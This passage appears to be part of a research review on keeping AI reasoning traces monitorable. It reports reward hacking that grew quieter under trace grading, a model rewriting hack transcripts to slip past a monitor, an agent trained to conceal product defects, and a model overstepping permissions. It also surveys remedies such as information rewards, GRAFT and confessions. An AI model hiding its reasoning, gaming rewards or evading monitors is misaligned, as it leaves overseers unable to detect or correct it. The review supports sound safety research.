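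The verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. After reading Redwood's first comments, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, but it did not publish the evidence for several of its claims. Redwood finds the analysis reasonable if the missing details are assumed to be favourable, and somewhat weaker if claims without evidence are ignored. A reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

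### A run at Google in which cheating became quieter

Google has measured a change similar to the one in Redwood's hypothetical scenario. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training rewards depend on traces, based on a small existing run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, solution features typical of reward gaming became 26% more common, while words associated with gaming became 61% less common in the text. The share of reward hacks that occurred without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

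If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Undisclosed hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while disclosed hacks would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. The model still disclosed most of its cheating, unlike the penalised agent in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, but the increase was in cheating that a monitor reading the traces would have missed.

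In a similar run after Google had stopped showing the grader the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The decline was therefore probably caused by grading the traces rather than by reinforcement learning in general. The run with graded traces was small, so the pressure may have been much more concentrated than in the 1.5% of trajectories that OpenAI's grader scored. It also concerned reward hacking, which is common in training and earns high reward. The result shows that the effect can occur in a developer's own training system without anyone intending it, but not how much grading is needed to cause it.

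### Routes that need no exposed grader

Both of Redwood Research's posts argue that accidental grading may affect traces less than two other mechanisms do: feedback spillover from rewards on the output, and training on text that earlier models wrote. Redwood therefore thinks activists and company staff would be mistaken to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from traces, since that might not be enough to keep the traces informative.

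Habits could pass from one generation of Anthropic's models to the next. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from previous models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, and Anthropic traces the chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So a company could stop grading traces and still train a model that inherits the effects of earlier grading. A reader commenting on Redwood's review adds that imitation could have this effect even if the older models were perfectly open, because it might teach a new model that its reasoning should look presentable.

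Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that the traces of Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than those of OpenAI's models. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the technical errors. Anthropic's models do not distinguish sharply between the trace and the output, and sometimes reason in the output, where ordinary rewards apply. He also suspects that some of the transcripts they imitate show a model acting on reasoning it never wrote down. If he is right, pressure on traces mostly changes how often a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does little to help it think without writing.

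The 8% error affected only three kinds of task, and programming was not one of them. A reader of Redwood Research's post wondered whether Anthropic's models can control their traces better on programming than on those three. This would be one of the few ways to look for the error's effect without retraining the model, though a difference would not be conclusive, because tasks vary in how much reasoning they need.

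### Models' control over their own traces

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a measure of this control in March 2026. The test set contains over 13,000 tasks in which a model solves a benchmark problem while following an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Across 13 reasoning models, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but still did not correct the failure. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised their scores only slightly.

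A model's low control over its reasoning is reassuring because a model that can't keep a forbidden word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. In a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, this control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, as can training on text that models have generated. This is compatible with the earlier result if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training a small model on mathematics problems doesn't reward it for following style instructions while it thinks, whereas a production run includes many tasks that reward following detailed instructions, and that habit might carry over to the trace. The finding about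 generated text is another reason to worry about training new models on the transcripts of old ones.

How well models can control their traces also varies between developers. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its traces better than any model current in October 2026, and that weaker Gemini models also had more control than OpenAI's models. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test did not yet exist.

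The November study also measured how well models perform without writing a trace. This performance improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's architecture. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and reasoning without a trace.

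Safety researchers already suspect such a loss in one released model, OpenAI's Astra, which they say does less of its reasoning in visible text than its predecessors (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Press reports attribute this to a looped design, in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports more broadly that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

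These trends make it harder to measure the effect of a grading error. If traces become less informative from one model to the next, the cause could be a grader that saw the traces, inherited habits, a better base model or a new architecture. Only a comparison within the same model, like Google's comparison or OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant, can separate the grader's effect from the others.

### What developers say they will do

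Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it does not train against monitors that read traces or internal activations, with two exceptions. One was the technical error. The other is that new models learn to imitate transcripts from older ones, and Anthropic selected some of those transcripts with filters that could read the traces. This filtering involved no reward, but it still affects which kinds of reasoning the new model learns to copy.

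Anthropic also keeps its training-run monitors out of the reward, and one of its tests shows how a model could learn to evade them. The main component of this monitoring caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. It did not reliably catch, for example, a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged all of them as severe. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% were no longer flagged as severe. Reinforcement learning against the monitor would give a policy far more than 50 attempts.

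When early users inside Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstepped its permissions, the company added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. It gave no reward for completing these tasks, so that the model could not increase its reward by overstepping covertly. At least in these tasks, this removes the conflict between completion reward and penalty that would encourage the model to hide its overstepping.

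OpenAI's stated position is similar, but its wording varies. In March 2026, OpenAI described an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. In April, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company aims to avoid "strong" direct pressure. The April wording would allow weak pressure, and an accident affecting 1.5% of trajectories might not breach it.

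The company also reports models' control over their traces in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has added monitorability results to the cards of four earlier models and has promised to include them in future cards for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. That condition may matter soon, since draganover notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces.

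Outside pressure for disclosure is growing. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that future development choices could easily make traces impossible to monitor, and recommends that companies publish standard evaluations of monitorability. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office. Yet an audit in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four indicators it proposes, which are how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the traces help the monitors.

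All four indicators describe the finished model, so they could miss the same rare omissions as OpenAI's score. To judge an exposure, Redwood Research asks for the average difference between the rewards a grader gives with and without access to the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. This figure describes the training run itself. A developer with saved trajectories could calculate it by running the grader twice, and it would not reveal how large the training run was.

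## Alternatives to rewarding a judge's opinion of the trace

Some remedies for gaming and obfuscation keep the judge but limit what its score can reinforce. A trainer can reward the trace only when the answer is right, use separate models for thinking and answering, or prevent a penalty on the output from affecting the trace's update, as in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Other researchers have changed the training signal so that the reward doesn't depend on a reader's opinion of the trace.

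### Rewarding traces that predict the output

A trace is no use to a monitor if the model would have produced the same output after any other trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, therefore reward the policy for traces that are informative about its own output. They measure this by the *mutual information* between the trace and the output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the output doesn't depend on the trace.

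GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, sixteen in this case, so the trainer can estimate the information in each trace by comparing it with the others:

informationᵢ = log p(outputᵢ | traceᵢ) − log (average of p(outputᵢ | trace) over all traces in the group)

Here p is the policy's own probability of writing that output after the prompt and a given trace. Suppose half of the traces for the fraction problem conclude that the numerator is 14 and half that it is 12. Suppose also that the policy answers with the number its trace concluded 90% of the time and with the other number 10% of the time. A response whose trace concludes 14 scores log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.59, if it answers 14, and log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −1.61, if it answers 12. If the policy answered 14 half the time whatever the trace concluded, every response would score zero.

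Anwar and colleagues divide this score by the output's length, multiply it by a constant, cap it and add it to the task reward. The calculation needs only the policy's own probabilities, so nobody has to label which responses are cheats and no monitor has to read the trace. Polishing a trace raises the reward only if it makes the output more predictable. The reward therefore directly targets unfaithful and uninformative traces, but not unsound ones, since faulty algebra that reliably leads to 12 scores as well as a valid derivation of 14. It also has little effect on questions where every trace leads to the same answer, because all the scores are then close to zero, however clear the traces are.

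The method rests on a proof that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the trace and the property of interest. If I is 0.02, the trace can add at most 20 percentage points. This mutual information cannot exceed the trace's information about the whole output, so a trace that is uninformative about the output can't help any monitor. But a trace that is informative about the output may still be useless to a monitor, since it might help predict the variable names in a program but not whether the program cheats.

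### Training with a monitor in the reward

Anwar and colleagues first added the information reward to runs whose reward already included a monitor's verdict on the trace. They used seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and three tasks with a known way to cheat.

| Task | Available cheat | With task and monitor rewards | With the information reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write short Python functions | Return only the answers to two visible tests | Cheating falls for about 400 steps, then returns while the trace hides it | The policy unlearns cheating |
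| Solve hard mathematics problems | Answer with any negative number | Cheating spreads and the trace hides it | Cheating never emerges |
| Translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Write a trivial statement that compiles | Cheating spreads and the trace hides it | Cheating falls but does not disappear |

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. In one problem about two melting snowballs, the right answer is 1/5. The policy trained without the information reward reasons to 1/2 but answers −50, which earns full marks. The policy trained with the information reward makes the same mistake but honestly gives the answer it reached, 1/2.

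On the Python and mathematics tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did under a method that requires labels, which rewards the policy for every trace that leads the monitor to the right verdict. However, these experiments encouraged cheating. The Python policy had first imitated examples of it, and the mathematics prompt hinted at negative answers.

### Repairing three degraded models

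The same reward can be used in a separate training stage, with no task reward or monitor. In this stage, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for changing how the model responds to a given trace. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons.

The first was a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to think briefly. That training had cut its median trace from 886 to 256 tokens without loss of accuracy, but a composite score for the legibility and completeness of its traces had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80. With a small β, the extra training raised the score to 0.90 and the median length to 598 tokens, while a larger β raised them to 0.86 and 341 tokens. GPT-5-mini rated the traces, but the reward did not use its ratings.

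Next they took the policy that cheated most after training against the monitor on the Python task. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original rate. Obfuscation learned by training against a monitor was therefore reversible, at least in this small model.

The remaining case was a customer-support agent built on gpt-oss-120b. Other researchers had trained it on invented company documents that required it to conceal product defects, and then on documents that described a monitor that checked for this. It learned to deny defects and to keep them out of its traces, though none of the documents showed an obfuscated trace. After 200 steps with the information reward, denials fell from 75.7% to zero and the agent disclosed every defect. The monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%, but that is weak evidence of better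 detection, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is also 100% accurate when the agent never lies.

The behaviour changed even though Anwar and colleagues designed the β penalty to limit such drift. The penalty compares outputs only after the same trace, so if the agent starts to write traces that acknowledge the defect, its answers can change with them.

### Undamaged models and side effects

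The gains on undamaged models were smaller and less predictable. For the original gpt-oss-120b, the composite score rose from 0.92 to 0.94 and the average trace became about 10% longer. In Qwen3-32B, the share of traces mentioning that the prompt might be a test rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the largest β Anwar and colleagues tried, but fell to 7.2% with the smallest. They could not determine whether the model was voicing suspicions it already had or becoming more suspicious.

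After training, Qwen3-32B also complied with only 5% to 12% of the harmful test prompts, down from 34.2%, although nothing in the reward favoured refusal. That change may be welcome, but a developer who adds a training stage to make traces informative would not want it to alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a later summary, reports more direct benefits on undamaged models. Monitors and probes of internal activations became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the trace became more relevant to the final answer.

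### How a policy could game the information reward

A policy could earn this reward by announcing its answer in the trace. If other traces in the group lead to different answers, "I will answer 14" makes 14 almost certain and earns as much as a full derivation. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme, the reward could turn the trace into a copy of the output. They did not observe this, and suggest that models tend to reason step by step and have not settled on their output while still writing the trace. The point about timing is not very reassuring, because a policy can draft an answer in its trace and then repeat it. Such a draft would still help a monitor that looks for cheating, since the cheat would appear in it, but it would not help anyone check the reasoning.

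They did see a cruder form of gaming. When they set the cap on the information reward too high, a three-billion-parameter policy often wrote very simple traces followed by degenerate outputs with no code.

A private code is a more serious possibility. The policy's own probabilities determine the score, so a trace that only the policy can interpret earns as much as one in plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations, rewarding the policy for solving them while making a monitor believe that it would fail. Without the information reward, a three-billion-parameter policy left steps out of its trace, fooled the monitor almost every time and solved about 60% of the equations. With it, the five runs diverged:

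- in one run, the policy stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote complete, legible solutions;
- in three, it wrote mistakes into its trace and ignored them when it answered, a weak form of code;
- in one, it wrote text that the monitor could not follow, which earned by far the highest information score but ruined its performance on the equations.

A seven-billion-parameter policy still misled the monitor about 80% of the time, until the researchers told the monitor not to reject a trace just for leaving out the final answer. The monitor was then almost fully accurate. Today's small models are evidently poor at reasoning in a private code, but the reward does not discourage it. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with a different model, which could not read such a code. They have not tested this, and it would bring back an outside reader whose blind spots the policy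 might exploit.

### Confining what a model learns from cheating

A monitor can influence training without being part of the reward. The simplest way is to discard the attempts it flags, but then the only cheats training can reinforce are the ones the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which keeps the flagged attempts but restricts where the model stores what it learns from them.

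GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to every layer of a model and freezes the rest. When the monitor flags nothing, training updates both sets. When it flags an attempt to cheat, training updates only the *forget* set, at double strength. Flagging doesn't change the reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding a cheat from the monitor. After training, the developer deletes the forget set. To make sure the model still works without it, GRAFT also trains the other set by itself on a related task that offers no way to cheat.

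In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game. It had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return its solution along with the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the check on how often it used each number, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

With a penalty for flagged attempts, the policy stopped replacing the test and instead removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of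 the time, so the drop in cheating depended on the routing.

The undetected cheats probably failed to spread because the complete model could already get full reward by replacing the test, and no other cheat scored higher. A penalty removes that option and leaves the undetected cheats as the easy way to score. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of six toy environments a 135-million-parameter model used both detected and undetected cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget set still reduced both. The forget set may take over part of what the model would otherwise learn from undetected cheats, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak.

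They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate transcripts of programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and a simulated monitor had labelled only a fifth of the cheats. When a prompt later told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest transcripts cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, GRAFT was not clearly better than most alternatives. Each method was trained only once.

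GRAFT addresses the conflict that makes hiding worthwhile, but it has drawbacks. The model often solves fewer tasks than one trained with a penalty. If every sampled attempt is a cheat, the model has no honest work to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. When Ward and colleagues left out the separate training of the remaining neurons, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments. The complete model also cheats freely during training, which would be risky for an agent with access to real systems.

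The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules instead of LLM judges, and models with at most eight billion parameters. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where a penalty was known to fail. They measured cheating and task success but did not test whether GRAFT keeps traces informative.

### Which monitor-based interventions held up

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with *screening*, which drops flagged attempts from training. They trained Qwen3-4B without a reasoning trace, so the monitors judged only outputs or internal activations. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests in a programming task, by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses in a medical chat, or by inventing details in short biographies. Most conditions had ten runs.

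On the programming task, the model still learned to cheat in most runs with a penalty from either an LLM judge or an activation probe. Under the judge's penalty, the share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed, labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both additions made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. They also misled judges that weren't used in training. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges from other companies fell by 30% to 34%.

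A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit. More capable judges started with about the same accuracy as less capable ones but lost less of it during training. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped one model and harmed another.

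When Wong and colleagues used a probe to penalise the policy, the policy's internal activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Screening completely prevented this shift, though the policy could still learn cheats that the probe had misclassified from the start. Screening with an LLM judge worked no better than a penalty.

The strength and frequency of penalties involved a similar tradeoff. Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it more often but increased the incentive to evade the probe, and in the strongest setup 40% of runs ended with the model returning only wrong answers. Without a monitor, 100% of runs learned to cheat on the hardest set of problems but only 60% did on the easiest, since a policy that often solves problems without cheating gains less from it.

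Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more attempts, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge with a penalty or a probe with screening. In the medical chat, both versions reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. For the biographies, the judge reduced cheating by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. The judge's success shows that including a verdict in the reward can work if the monitor is good enough. But the improved setups need a larger judge and suitable easy problems, and they produce more false alarms. The study also does not establish what such a penalty would do to a reasoning trace.

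### Checkable solutions and separate confessions

An older idea is to reward solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training only for correct answers could make solutions to grade-school math problems harder to follow. They then trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger "prover" to play two roles. They rewarded the prover in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. Each round of training exposed the verifier to errors designed to fool it.

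As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method addresses persuasive but unsound reasoning, because the verifier keeps learning from solutions that fooled it. However, it yields somewhat lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, and it requires problems with known answers. It also produces a model skilled at deception, and Ward and colleagues cite the work as evidence that training against a judge can lead to misbehaviour too subtle for the judge to detect.

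OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) leaves the trace alone and trains the model to write a confession after its answer about whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that edited its tests keeps any reward it got for doing so and can get more by admitting it. The confession reward therefore does not conflict with the answer reward, whereas a penalty for written plans does.

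OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. When the model misbehaved or concealed a fault in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved honesty. The method assumes that a model can learn to admit misconduct more easily than to deny it convincingly, which is most plausible when the misconduct is blatant. A model could still learn to fool the confession judge, and it cannot confess to a mistake it has not recognised. Confessions also do not discourage misconduct, so a developer still has to act on them.

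### Measuring whether the trace did the work

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, detect cheating by measuring how early a trace becomes sufficient to earn the reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts a trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of these rewards. For example, if an honest trace earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when cut after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, the area is about 0.28. A model that finds the answer in the prompt might earn 0.6 with no trace and 1 at every later cut, for an area of 0.95. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

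To test TRACE, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one loophole, the problem's ID number was the right answer. The model learned to copy it after an ordinary-looking derivation, sometimes introducing an error just before the end to reach that number. In the main comparison, TRACE detected cheating over 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter trace monitor in mathematics, and over 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming. In a test on one three-billion-parameter model, TRACE's F1 score was nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

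TRACE addresses cheats that leave no sign in the text, which tend to be simple. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3, the policy had to work it out in its trace, and a large monitor could detect the cheating by reading the trace. TRACE is less suitable for easy or multiple-choice questions, because a model may know or guess the answer before it starts to write. A model that keeps writing long after it has found the answer honestly would also score high. TRACE also takes extra computation, because the model has to answer again at every cut, five times per cut in mathematics.

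Wang and colleagues expected that a policy would learn to game a penalty on high TRACE scores, but did not test this. Some of Zhou and Tao's policies used filler to evade a similar penalty, which suggests that the expectation is correct. A developer can also use the scores outside the reward, to help remove the loophole itself. In a run where a quarter of the problems contained a leaked answer, Wang and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by their scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the ID numbers as the leak, but failed to when a trace monitor had sorted the responses.
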